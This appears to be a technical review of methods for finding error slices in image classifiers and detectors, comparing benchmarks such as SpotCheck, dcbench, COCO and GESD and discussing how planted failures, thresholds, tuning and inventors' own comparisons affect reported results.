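| Background | colour | white or grey |
| Background | texture | plain or speckled |
| Each kind of object | presence | absent or present |
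| Each kind of object | size | normal or small |
| Each kind of object | colour | blue or orange |
| Each kind of object | texture | solid or striped |
| Squares only | number | one or two |

The model is a ResNet-18, a small image classifier that must detect whether a picture contains a square. For each test case, the program picks six to eight features to vary at random from picture to picture and keeps the others fixed. It also records whether the square is above or below the middle of the picture.

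Each failing slice is defined by five to seven feature values and contains every picture that matches all of them. For example, a slice with five features could contain every picture with a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. Requiring the text to be orange would add a sixth feature. Each added feature roughly halves the number of matching pictures, so a slice with five features contains about one picture in 32, and a slice with seven contains about one in 128.

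Different lists of slices can describe the same failures. Suppose a model fails whenever the square is orange or striped. Its failures can be divided equally well into "orange" and "blue and striped", or into "striped" and "orange and solid". If the benchmark used the first division, a method that returned the second would score zero, even though both cover the same pictures. To prevent this, Plumb and colleagues require any two slices in a model to have opposite values on at least two features. This rule is one reason the slices need so many features, and it makes each additional slice more closely related to the earlier ones.

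### Causing the failures and ruling out others

To plant a failure, SpotCheck gives every training picture in the slice the wrong label. The test pictures keep their correct labels.

Plumb and colleagues tried less drastic methods on 50 test cases. When they flipped each label in a slice with a probability of 50%, the models learned all the intended failures in 36 cases. At 30%, this happened in only five cases. Leaving the slice out of the training data never worked, because the models did about as well on pictures from that slice as on the rest. SpotCheck therefore can't easily reproduce failures caused by a lack of examples, such as those a model might have on a rare disease.

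After training, Plumb and colleagues checked that each model's accuracy was near zero inside the planted slices and about 99% outside them. They take this to rule out any other coherent failures. But a model could still average 99% while failing on one very narrow slice, since a slice defined by seven features contains only about 0.8% of the pictures. Researchers can check for such a slice directly. A definition can set each of the eight features to either value or leave it open, so there are only 3⁸ − 1 = 6,560 possible definitions, and the program can generate as many pictures as needed for each.

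Even in SpotCheck, the failures are fully known only for the listed features. Plumb and colleagues note that one could compute any number of other properties, such as the distance between two objects. But accuracy outside the planted slices is high, so an important failure based on one of those properties is unlikely.

SpotCheck uses real networks rather than the simulated models of Eyuboglu and colleagues, so researchers can also test methods that search a classifier's own embedding.

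### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

SpotCheck's measures start with the precision of a proposed set, which is the share of its members that belong to a particular true slice. If the precision is at least 0.8, the set belongs to that slice. The recall of a true slice is the share of its members that appear in any of the sets that belong to it, and the slice counts as found if its recall is at least 0.8. Two rates then summarize the result:

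discovery rate = true slices found / all true slices

false discovery rate = proposed sets that belong to no true slice / all proposed sets

Suppose a model has two failing slices, A and B, and A contains 100 pictures. A method returns three sets.

| Proposed set | Pictures in the set | Members of A | Members of B | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 0 | A |
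| 3 | 50 | 0 | 0 | neither |

Sets 1 and 2 each have a precision of 45/50 = 0.9, so both belong to A. They share no pictures and together cover 90 of A's 100 members, so A counts as found. No set belongs to B. The discovery rate is therefore 1/2, and the false discovery rate is 1/3.

Neither set is enough alone, because each covers only 45% of A. Plumb and colleagues allow sets to be combined because a user who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the model fails on zebras. This assumes that the user notices the connection, which is probably harder when a method splits a slice into many pieces.

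Recall matters because the returned images can all belong to the planted slice and still misrepresent it. In one of Eyuboglu and colleagues' examples, the planted slice is people with glasses, but the images returned show men with glasses. Plumb and colleagues point out that a user might wrongly conclude that the model has a gender bias. Precision-at-10 can't detect this problem, since every man with glasses counts as a correct match.

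The fixed thresholds can make small differences look large. If sets 1 and 2 contained 39 members of A instead of 45, their precision would be 0.78 and neither would belong to A, so the discovery rate would fall from 1/2 to zero. A user might still recognize what the pictures have in common.

When Plumb and colleagues compute the false discovery rate, they count only as far down a method's ranked list as they need to reach its discovery rate. In the example, set 3 counts as a false alarm only if the method ranks it above set 1 or set 2. They also leave out test cases in which a method finds no true slice, because it is unclear where to stop counting. If a method often finds none, its false discovery rate therefore covers fewer cases, and probably easier ones.

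### PlaneSpot

Alongside SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues introduced a slice-discovery method, PlaneSpot. It compresses the classifier's embedding of each image to two numbers with scvis, a technique biologists developed to identify cell types. It then adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third number and clusters the images with a mixture model. It ranks clusters with many errors and a high error rate first. PlaneSpot compresses the embeddings because clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions. In a separate test, it found fewer slices with eight or 16 dimensions than with two or four.

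### What makes a slice hard to find

Plumb and colleagues ran PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Domino and Barlow on 100 test cases with one to three failing slices each. Barlow, which Singla and colleagues published in 2021, fits a decision tree to the features of a separate network. Each method searched the test pictures that contain a square and could return up to ten sets of them. The program set the number of slices, their features and the complexity of the pictures independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each.

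When a model had more failing slices, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. A common reason was that a method merged several true slices into one set. An average of 33% to 57% of the pictures in missed slices were in such a merged set, depending on the method. For Barlow, another 44% were in sets with too many pictures from outside any failing slice.

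Merging could come from the embedding, if it doesn't separate the slices, or from the clustering. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for ten cases with a lot of merging and could easily see the slices as separate groups in eight of them. They conclude that the search methods cause the merging. This is good evidence about PlaneSpot, but they didn't inspect the other methods' embeddings this way.

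The rule against ambiguous slices may also contribute. Each additional slice is more closely related to the earlier ones, so models with three slices may also have slices that are easier to confuse. The COCO experiment described below helps with this problem because its slices are about different objects.

Narrower slices were harder to find for every method except Spotlight. A slice defined by seven features is also about a quarter the size of one defined by five, so the experiment doesn't show whether the longer definition or the smaller number of pictures makes them harder to find.

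All four methods were also less likely to find a slice if its definition included the position of the square. Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the classifier's own embedding, were less sensitive to which features defined a slice than Domino and Barlow, which use another network's embedding. A general-purpose network may not record every detail that matters to a particular classifier.

### Tuning without the answers

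Every method has settings that the user must choose. Plumb and colleagues tuned one main setting per method on 20 additional test cases, using the known slices to see which value worked best. The table gives the lowest and highest discovery rates among the values they tried.

| Method | Setting | Lowest discovery rate | Highest discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | maximum depth of the decision tree | 0.07 | 0.48 |
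| Spotlight | minimum weight of a proposed set | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Domino | weight of the errors relative to coherence (γ) | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| PlaneSpot | weight of the classifier's confidence | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The ranges depend on which values were tried, so they don't show which method is most sensitive. But a poor setting can make a good method perform badly. PlaneSpot's rate was lowest when it ignored the classifier's confidence.

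Someone who debugs a real model has no list of its failing slices and so can't tune a method this way. A model with both broad and narrow failures may also need more than one setting. Spotlight had a discovery rate of 0.88 with a minimum weight of either 0.01 or 0.02, but the two settings differed markedly in how well they found slices with five, six or seven features. The methods were tuned for SpotCheck on similar problems with known answers, so a user can expect worse results on a real model.

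### The same questions with real photographs

Plumb and colleagues used COCO to test whether these patterns also hold for photographs. The model had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. Broad slices depended on one kind of object and narrow slices on two. In some narrow slices the second object had to be absent, as in photographs of bicycles without a backpack.

A planted failure counted as learned if the model's recall (the share of target objects it detected) was at least 20 points lower inside the slice than outside. Of the 90 models, 65 learned every planted failure, and the success rate was lower when a model had to learn more than one.

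| Slices planted in each model | Models trained | Models that learned all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 26 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 |

The successful models with three slices also had a smaller share of narrow slices, so a simple comparison would mix up the effects of number and breadth. Plumb and colleagues therefore created two more sets of test cases. In the first set, of 82 cases, they planted one to three broad slices per model. In the second, of 70 cases, they planted a single slice per model, narrow in 48 cases and broad in 22.

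Both patterns held on COCO. The methods generally found a smaller share of the slices when there were more of them, even though all were broad. They also did worse on narrow slices, even when there was only one. COCO doesn't have the labels to test the other findings, such as the effect of an object's texture.

Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5, so a set of images could match a slice even if half of them came from outside it. The methods still found a much smaller share of the slices than in SpotCheck. The researchers warn against treating a discovery rate from SpotCheck as an estimate of performance on real images.

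### Why false alarms can no longer be counted

In the COCO experiment, Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate a false discovery rate because the models probably had natural failing slices too. If the three sets in the earlier example came from COCO, set 3 could be a natural failing slice, and the actual false discovery rate would then be zero instead of 1/3.

The discovery rate also changes meaning, becoming the share of planted slices found. If the model had three natural failing slices besides the planted slices A and B, a method that found only A would still score 1/2, even though it had found one of five failing slices.

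Researchers can estimate some false alarms without knowing the true failures if they start from a fixed list of named properties. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) does this for language models. It compares a model's error rates on questions with and without each yes-or-no property, such as being long. It then shuffles the labels among the questions to create decoys, which have no real connection with the errors. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 8 of 200 decoys have an error gap above some threshold. We would expect chance alone to put 10 × 8/200 = 0.4 properties above it, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.4/6, or about 7%.

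This estimate can be wrong. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no pattern was real, their full procedure still reported at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of repetitions, depending on the dataset. It also missed most moderate effects, detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points less than 4% of the time in simulations with 115 to 160 examples. The procedure also can't score a set of images that a clustering method has grouped without a description, because someone would first have to name what the images have in common and decide which new images share it.

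### Do planted slices resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted failures differ from natural ones, and whether training on wrong labels affects the search methods' performance. They consider it unlikely that every example in a natural failing slice was mislabelled in training. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) avoids the problem by testing Domino and PlaneSpot on natural errors in COCO and having people judge the results.

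Planted slices may be easier to find than slices where a network fails because it saw too few examples. To give wrong answers only inside a planted slice, a network has to learn which images belong to it, so its embedding is likely to separate them from the rest, which helps methods like Spotlight and PlaneSpot. A network that saw too few examples may never have learned the distinction.

Wrong labels could also favour the method in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, which was tested on a version of SpotCheck with fewer features. The method groups test images by which training images most affected the model's errors on them. In SpotCheck, the errors in a slice share an obvious source, the slice's mislabelled training images, while natural errors may have no such source.

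Natural failures can also be much milder than planted ones. Earlier researchers had found that an ImageNet classifier relied on the hands of people holding a tench, a freshwater fish, to recognize it. This suggests that the model fails on tench that nobody is holding. Plumb and colleagues examined a map of the model's embedding and then tested the model on 40 Google images of each of three kinds. It recognized all 40 tench that people were holding, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater, though the size of the gap is uncertain with so few images. The original description was probably too broad, since the model recognized nearly all the tench in nets. Even underwater it was right 88% of the time, whereas a SpotCheck model is almost always wrong inside a planted slice.

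Some natural slices have no clear boundary. For photographs of people with baseball gloves, the model's confidence dropped gradually towards a region of the map where the people were not on a baseball field. The model was also less confident about many photographs near that region that did show a baseball field. In SpotCheck, by contrast, a picture either matches every feature in the slice's definition or lies outside the slice.

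## Do the tests agree on which slice-discovery method is best?

Slice-discovery methods rank differently across the published tests. PlaneSpot found the largest share of slices in all three experiments by Plumb and colleagues, who developed it, but it scored lowest on every type of slice when Yu and colleagues ran it on dcbench.

| Test | Measure | PlaneSpot | Domino | Spotlight | Barlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
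| SpotCheck | discovery rate | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| COCO | discovery rate | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| OpenImages | discovery rate | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| dcbench, correlation slices | precision-at-10 | 0.261 | 0.362 | 0.323 | not tested |
| dcbench, rare slices | precision-at-10 | 0.181 | 0.525 | 0.287 | not tested |
| dcbench, noisy-label slices | precision-at-10 | 0.294 | 0.517 | 0.432 | not tested |

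On OpenImages, another collection of photographs, the model had to tell birds from other animals. Each planted slice was one kind of bird, such as chickens.

Domino and Spotlight also reverse order between SpotCheck and COCO, and the differences are probably too large to be due to chance. PlaneSpot's lead on photographs is less certain. On COCO it scores 0.10 higher than Domino, with a standard error of 0.05 on each score, and on OpenImages the top three methods are within about one standard error of each other.

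### Ten images or the whole slice

Precision-at-10 ignores how much of a slice a method covers, while SpotCheck requires the method to cover 80% of it. PlaneSpot might therefore cover slices well but rank their members badly. Yu and colleagues also computed average precision, which combines the precision at many depths of the ranked list. PlaneSpot was still last on all three slice types, although its gap to Spotlight on rare slices shrank from 10.6 points to 2.1. So the focus on ten images explains at most part of the reversal.

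The number of sets each test scores may matter more. In SpotCheck, a method can return ten sets, and several can jointly cover a slice. Yu and colleagues scored only one set per method, so a method had to rank the right set first. PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 20 images with 15 errors gets 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, while a cluster of 200 images with 60 errors gets 0.3 × 60 = 18. If Yu and colleagues used this ranking, a small planted slice could rank below a larger group with a lower error rate. That would fit PlaneSpot's especially low score on rare slices, but this explanation is untested.

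### The type and severity of the planted failure

Plumb and colleagues planted every failure with wrong labels, whereas most dcbench settings use rare subclasses or spurious correlations. This difference can't fully explain the conflicting results, because PlaneSpot also came last on dcbench's noisy-label slices, 22 points behind Domino.

The severity of the failures could still affect the ranking. SpotCheck mislabels every training picture in a slice, while dcbench mislabels at most 30%. A SpotCheck model's confidence in the correct class therefore clearly separates a slice from the other pictures, and the tuning experiment showed that PlaneSpot depends heavily on this signal. The signal would probably be less useful if the failures were milder, but neither team varied the severity to test its effect on the ranking.

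### The embedding each method searches

An experiment traced Spotlight's advantage over Domino on SpotCheck to its embedding. Plumb and colleagues replaced Domino's CLIP embedding with the classifier's own embedding, which Spotlight uses, and kept Domino's clustering algorithm. Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's 0.79, and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

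They suspect that CLIP does better on COCO because it was trained on photographs, which look more like COCO's images than like SpotCheck's coloured shapes. This is plausible, but they report the swap only for SpotCheck. To test it, they would need to run Spotlight on COCO with CLIP's embedding and see whether it catches up.

The embedding may also have affected PlaneSpot's results on dcbench. Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings for the older methods as well as their own, so the version of PlaneSpot that came last in their test was slightly different from the one that came first elsewhere. It is not clear whether the change hurt PlaneSpot, because they tried other embeddings only for their own method. In the original dcbench experiments, Domino worked better on photographs with CLIP than with the classifier's own embedding. But PlaneSpot compresses the embedding to two dimensions, which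 with CLIP may mostly record what a photograph shows and lose the detail that confuses the classifier.

The compression technique also affects PlaneSpot's results. Plumb and colleagues replaced scvis with principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler technique that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. PlaneSpot's discovery rate on COCO fell from 0.48 to 0.33, below Domino's 0.38. With t-SNE, which tries to keep similar images close together, the rate stayed at 0.48.

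### One failing slice or several

Domino beat PlaneSpot on COCO when the model had a single broad planted slice. PlaneSpot did better when there were several broad slices, and the two performed about equally on a single narrow one. PlaneSpot's overall lead on COCO therefore depends on how many of the test's models have several planted slices.

This helps explain Domino's lead on dcbench, where Yu and colleagues scored only the worst slice in each setting. The match is imperfect because many of the dcbench models have other planted slices that weren't scored. This also doesn't explain why PlaneSpot did worse than Spotlight.

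### Settings and thresholds

Plumb and colleagues reused their SpotCheck settings on OpenImages and expect their COCO settings to be imperfect. The comparison favors a method whose best settings carry over well from shapes to photographs, but they didn't measure by how much.

Two sets of results for Domino on dcbench give some idea of how much the procedure matters. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* also reports Domino's precision-at-10 on photographs.

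| Results from | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 0.525 | 0.362 | 0.517 |
| *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The two sources' scores for the same method on the same benchmark differ by 8 to 13 points, and the sources disagree about whether rare or correlation slices are harder. Part of the difference is probably because Yu and colleagues score only the worst slice. PlaneSpot scores 10 points below Domino on correlation slices, a gap no larger than these differences, but 34 points below it on rare slices, a much larger gap.

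COCO's looser thresholds could also change the order. Suppose slice A has 55 images, slice B has 45, and a method returns all 100 as one set. The set belongs to neither slice at SpotCheck's threshold of 0.8, so the method finds nothing, but at COCO's threshold of 0.5 the set belongs to A and the method counts as finding A. Looser thresholds therefore favor methods that merge slices, and merging was most common in PlaneSpot's failures on SpotCheck. Rescoring the COCO results at 0.8 would show whether the threshold changes the order, but Plumb and colleagues report them only at 0.5.

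### Grouping mistakes by their source in the training data

InfEmbed, the method in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, uses a different idea of coherence, in which the mistakes in a slice should have the same cause in the training data. It estimates how the loss on a test image z would change if someone removed a training image z′ and trained the model again. The estimate uses

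influence(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient, which describes how the loss on an image changes with each of the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Comparing test images by their influence from every training image would take a very long list of numbers. InfEmbed instead gives each image a list of 100 numbers, chosen so that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results approximates the influence. It then groups the test images with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

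A simplified case that considers only the model's last layer, and leaves out H, shows which images end up together. The similarity of two test images is then

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′)

where y is the correct answer, p the predicted probabilities and x the image's embedding, and the primes mark the second image. Suppose a model gives two photographs of cats a 10% probability of being a cat and 90% of being a dog. For each, y − p is (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. If the model instead gives the second cat a 95% probability of being a cat, the factor is only 0.09. The method therefore tends to put similar mistakes on similar images in the same group.

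Errors that share a cause may not form a slice that a person can name. On ImageNet, InfEmbed put vine snakes and analogue clocks in one slice. The researchers looked for the source of these errors among the test images, which they used instead of the training images for simplicity. The images with the most harmful influence all contained clock hands, which resemble thin snakes. Knowing this could help a developer repair the model, but the slice would score low on precision-at-10 if the known slice were "vine snakes".

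The table compares InfEmbed's precision-at-10 on dcbench with Domino's.

| Data | Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Photographs | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| EEG recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| EEG recordings | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

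InfEmbed wins eight of the nine comparisons. The three EEG comparisons involve only ten models each, so InfEmbed's loss in one of them and its small lead on rare slices in another are weak evidence. The paper also reports that InfEmbed wins in 1,219 of the 1,235 individual settings. That is hard to reconcile with its two-point lead on X-rays with planted correlations, because a win in a setting with one planted slice requires a lead of at least ten points.

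On SpotCheck, InfEmbed has the highest discovery rate, 0.91 against 0.85 for PlaneSpot, but also the highest false discovery rate, 0.15 against 0.07. This comparison is weak because the methods were probably tested on different versions of SpotCheck. InfEmbed's version varies only four features, too few for most of the original slices, which have five to seven. The scores for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those Plumb and colleagues reported, so they probably come from the original, harder version.

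Replacing k-means in InfEmbed with each of two other clustering algorithms gave discovery rates of 0.92 and 0.89, so InfEmbed's results on this test seem to depend more on the embedding than on the clustering algorithm.

### Grouping mistakes by concept

CB-SLICE, which Konforti and colleagues published in May 2026, works only on concept bottleneck models. These models predict concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then use the concept scores to predict the class. CB-SLICE takes the misclassified validation images and changes one concept at a time to find which concepts most affect the predicted class. It then clusters the images by their scores for those concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

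Konforti and colleagues tested it on four datasets with two known slices each. In their version of CelebA, the model predicts a person's sex, and the slices are blond men and women with heavy makeup. The MetaShift slices are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, which they made from handwritten digits, the model adds two digits. Most pairs of ones are red, and one slice is the pairs of ones that are not. The other is pairs of twos, which are rare in the data.

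The table gives precision-at-10 for models that learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| K-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

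CB-SLICE's lead is larger when the measure is the share of the whole matched set that belongs to the known slice. On Waterbirds, this share is 70% for CB-SLICE and 17% for Domino.

CB-SLICE has two advantages in this test. First, the model learns concepts that include the properties defining the known slices: the background in Waterbirds, blond hair and makeup in CelebA, and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. Second, CB-SLICE works directly with the concept scores, although all the methods search the same concept models. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse when the concept labels are noisy or incomplete. A failure that depends on an unlabelled property, such as a chest drain in ChestX-ray14, would be a much harder test.

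CB-SLICE's other advantage is that it searches only the model's mistakes, which Konforti and colleagues consider a likely reason for its success. Suppose 5% of images belong to minority groups, and the model is wrong on 30% of those and 1% of the rest. Minority images then make up about 61% of the mistakes, so even a random set of mistakes would contain many of them. Running Domino on the mistakes alone would show how much of CB-SLICE's lead comes from this step.

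The choice of validation images can affect the scores too. On Waterbirds, Domino had a perfect precision-at-10 in the FACTS experiments, but Konforti and colleagues measured only 0.53 on an ordinary network. They took their validation images from the training set, where few birds appear on the "wrong" background, while the official validation set doesn't have this imbalance. Images from rarer slices are less likely to be picked by chance, which may explain part of the difference.

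### Who wins when the inventors run the test

In each of these four papers, the paper's own new method comes first, with few exceptions. PlaneSpot leads all three experiments by Plumb and colleagues. Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, looks for high-loss images that lie close together in the embedding. It leads on all three slice types in dcbench, with a precision-at-10 of 0.474 on correlation slices, 0.611 on rare slices and 0.606 on noisy-label slices. InfEmbed, however, loses one dcbench comparison and has the worst false discovery rate on SpotCheck, and CB-SLICE is only level with GEORGE on one version of MetaShift.

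This pattern could arise because methods are steadily improving, so it doesn't show that the comparisons are unfair. But researchers are less likely to publish a method that loses, and they usually know better how to tune their own. They also choose the test, and a method designed with certain failures in mind will tend to do well on a test that contains them. Winning the inventors' own comparison is therefore weak evidence that a method would win elsewhere, as PlaneSpot's results on dcbench illustrate.

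The ranking of the older methods is more informative, because the researchers had not developed any of them and so had no reason to favour one. Domino scored higher than Spotlight on COCO, on all three slice types in dcbench and on all four of Konforti and colleagues' datasets. The two scored almost the same on OpenImages. Spotlight scored clearly higher only on SpotCheck, and Domino scored about as well there once it used the classifier's embedding. On dcbench, Domino scored higher even though both methods used CLIP, so its clustering algorithm seems to help too.

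The size of Domino's lead is less certain. Spotlight scored about as low as plain k-means in Konforti and colleagues' experiments, and poor settings could be partly responsible, since its results on SpotCheck depended strongly on one setting. Still, results from three separate teams support trying Domino before Spotlight on photographs. The evidence for MCSD and CB-SLICE comes only from their inventors, as none of the other three papers tests either method.

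## Can people or models supply the missing labels?

Natural failures, unlike planted ones, have no labels until someone studies a model's mistakes. People can sort the mistakes by hand, or a second model can describe the images and a program can then search for descriptions linked to many errors.

### How people labelled GESD

GESD is a public dataset of natural failures in object detection and segmentation. A detector draws a box around each object and names it, while a segmentation model outlines it. Zhang and colleagues presented a first version of the dataset in December 2025. They built it in four steps:

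1. They ran four detectors and one segmentation model on 12,116 images from COCO, KITTI (street scenes) and a set of face photographs, and pooled all the missed objects and false detections.
2. Three computer-vision researchers studied the pool and defined 42 slices, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation.
3. Annotators spent 1,500 person-hours checking which instances fit each definition and correcting their boxes and outlines.
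4. The team replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the right answer.

The slices are specific, such as closed umbrellas that detectors miss and dumpsters that they mistake for trucks. The smallest has 12 open suitcases, and the largest has 2,449 red traffic signs mistaken for stop signs. Together they contain about 14,800 instances, so annotation took roughly six minutes per instance, including time spent on instances that the annotators rejected.

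### Pooled errors do not describe one model

GESD's slices come from the pooled errors of several models, so any one model may still do well on a given slice. Suppose a slice contains 100 closed umbrellas and each of four detectors misses a different 25. All 100 enter the pool as errors, although every detector finds 75 of them.

The published slice sizes also suggest that the labels aren't specific to one model. Six slices, including closed umbrellas and open suitcases, have exactly the same number of instances in the detection and segmentation lists. Different models are unlikely to make the same number of errors on all six, so the annotators probably reused one set of labels.

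Pooling errors across detectors does less damage if the detectors fail on the same things, and some evidence suggests they do. *HiBug2* compared four detectors on cars and pedestrians in KITTI and found that the worst tenth of slices for one detector overlapped with the worst tenth for another by 86% on average. For three image classifiers the overlap was 31%, so pooling their errors would be much harder to justify. Most of the detectors in the comparison were different from GESD's, and labeling slices for a new detector would still require counting that detector's own errors.

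### What overwriting the other predictions changes

The overwriting makes it possible to count false alarms, which Plumb and colleagues couldn't do on COCO. Every remaining error belongs to a labelled slice, so a set that matches no labelled slice is a false alarm.

The drawback is that no single network produced these predictions, which combine errors from five networks with thousands of corrected answers. A method such as Spotlight therefore has no matching embedding to search. The overwriting also removes the isolated mistakes and undefined failures that a developer would normally have to search through to find a slice.

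This makes some slices very easy to find. Judging by their descriptions, the 21 detection slices involve only 14 combinations of object class and error type (a missed object or a false detection). For example, the only slice of missed umbrellas covers closed umbrellas, so after the overwriting every missed umbrella is closed.

A program could therefore list the errors by class and type and draw ten at random from each list, without using an embedding or analyzing any images. The expected precisions for the slices within one list add up to at least 1, so the average over all slices would be at least 14/21, or 0.67.

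### The comparison on GESD

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods with their own, GH-ESD, which matches image regions to written descriptions of possible failures. HiBug and its successor HiBug2 tag images and look for tags linked to errors. FACTS clusters whole images, so the researchers marked an image as wrong if the model mispredicted any object in it. The table gives each method's precision among the first 5, 10 and 20 instances, averaged over the detection slices.

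| Method | First 5 | First 10 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD scores 0.73 on precision-at-10 and HiBug2 scores 0.63, but when both use Gemini, GH-ESD leads by only 0.01 on the first five instances. GH-ESD's scores on individual slices range from 0.2 to 1.0, so its average over 21 slices has a standard error of about 0.05. Its lead is probably real but not large. The comparison doesn't include the simple sorting by class and error type, which should score about 0.67.

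The first version of *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.73 against 0.31, comparing its method only with FACTS and HiBug. Adding HiBug2 as a baseline cut the method's lead from 42 points to 10.

GH-ESD can score highly without identifying the right failure. Its best match for the slice of people in cars whom detectors miss was "out of focus person", with a precision of 0.9. In the segmentation test, its best match for occluded aeroplanes with badly drawn outlines was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", also with a precision of 0.9. A developer who responded by collecting more photographs of painted aeroplanes would not be addressing the occlusion problem.

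### How HiBug2 tags images and searches the tags

HiBug2 first uses GPT to list attributes. GPT compares pairs of images to find properties that vary in the dataset, and suggests others that could make the task difficult, such as occlusion. HiBug2 then gives every image one tag for each attribute, for example "sitting" for the pose of a teddy bear. The whole procedure takes about half an hour for 10,000 images.

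The program then searches for error slices, which are combinations of tags on which the model's accuracy is more than 20 points below its overall accuracy. It starts with single tags and adds one at a time. Adding a tag can only make a slice smaller, so once a combination has fewer than ten images, the program can skip all longer combinations that contain it.

The tags describe the images, not the model, so a developer can reuse them after retraining. The developer then only has to count the new model's errors, which takes a few seconds. This partly solves the problem of slice labels going out of date.

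The number of slices is hard to interpret, though. HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices for the classifier ResNet18 on five classes of bear from ImageNet. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, a slice of ten images on which it is no worse than usual still has about a 5% chance of being counted as an error slice. Many of the slices also overlap. Retraining ResNet18 on 20 photographs of white, sitting teddy bears raised accuracy on that slice from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy on overlapping slices rose from 84.0% to 86.2%, and on the others it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%.

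### How GH-ESD scores written hypotheses

Tags describe relations between objects poorly. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who built *VISLIX* to analyse the errors of object detectors, give the example of a car hidden by a tree. The tags "car", "tree" and "occluded" would also fit a photograph in which a bus hides the car and a tree stands elsewhere.

GH-ESD uses whole descriptions instead. A language model writes some of them from the task alone, such as "bicycle at night", and others from captions of regions in the dataset. A vision-language model then answers whether a given region fits a description. GH-ESD uses the model's numerical preferences for "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, to compute a score between 0 and 1:

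score = exp(z_yes) / [ exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no) ]

If the description names a real failure, the model under test should make more errors on regions that match the description better. GH-ESD takes the regions with a score above 0.5, ranks them, and fits a line to error against score within a window that slides down the ranking. It keeps the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

Choosing the steepest line favours chance patterns, because a few errors at one end of a short window can produce a steep slope. So Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which did about as well. Both versions were slightly better than a fixed error threshold at separating descriptions that match GESD's slices from those that don't.

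The scores depend heavily on the labelling model and on the form of its answer. On the version of NICO++ with the strongest correlation, precision-at-10 was 0.51 with SigLIP, a fast model that compares embeddings, and 0.69 with Qwen2.5-VL, the model GH-ESD normally uses. In another test, reading the model's preferences for "yes" and "no", as GH-ESD does, scored 0.47, while asking the model for a number scored 0.23 and allowing "not sure" as a third answer scored 0.18.

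Most of GH-ESD's success on GESD comes from descriptions that a language model wrote without looking at the data. These alone had a precision-at-10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for descriptions based on captions. The model's guesses about what makes detection difficult are evidently close to what three experts noticed. This helps find common failures, but GESD can't measure how well the method finds failures that neither the experts nor the language model would think of.

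### How accurate are the tags?

*HiBug2* argues that a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average. This is true if most of the tagged images belong to the slice, but they may not if the property is rare.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a rare property, and a model's error rate is 60% on those and 10% on the rest. A tagger recognizes 95% of the images that have the property and correctly rejects 95% of those that don't. It tags 95 of the 100 images, but also 495 others, so only 16% of the tagged images belong to the slice. The error rate is about 18% on the tagged images and 10% on the untagged ones, so the tagger's mistakes shrink the measured gap from 50 points to eight, which is below *Domino*'s margin of ten.

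Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues measured this effect on real photographs in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025). They tested whether an image classifier recognized the subjects of CelebA's 202,599 portraits as people. It was right 94% of the time, but often labelled people in hats as objects. They tagged the portraits with CLIP and compared the results with CelebA's human labels.

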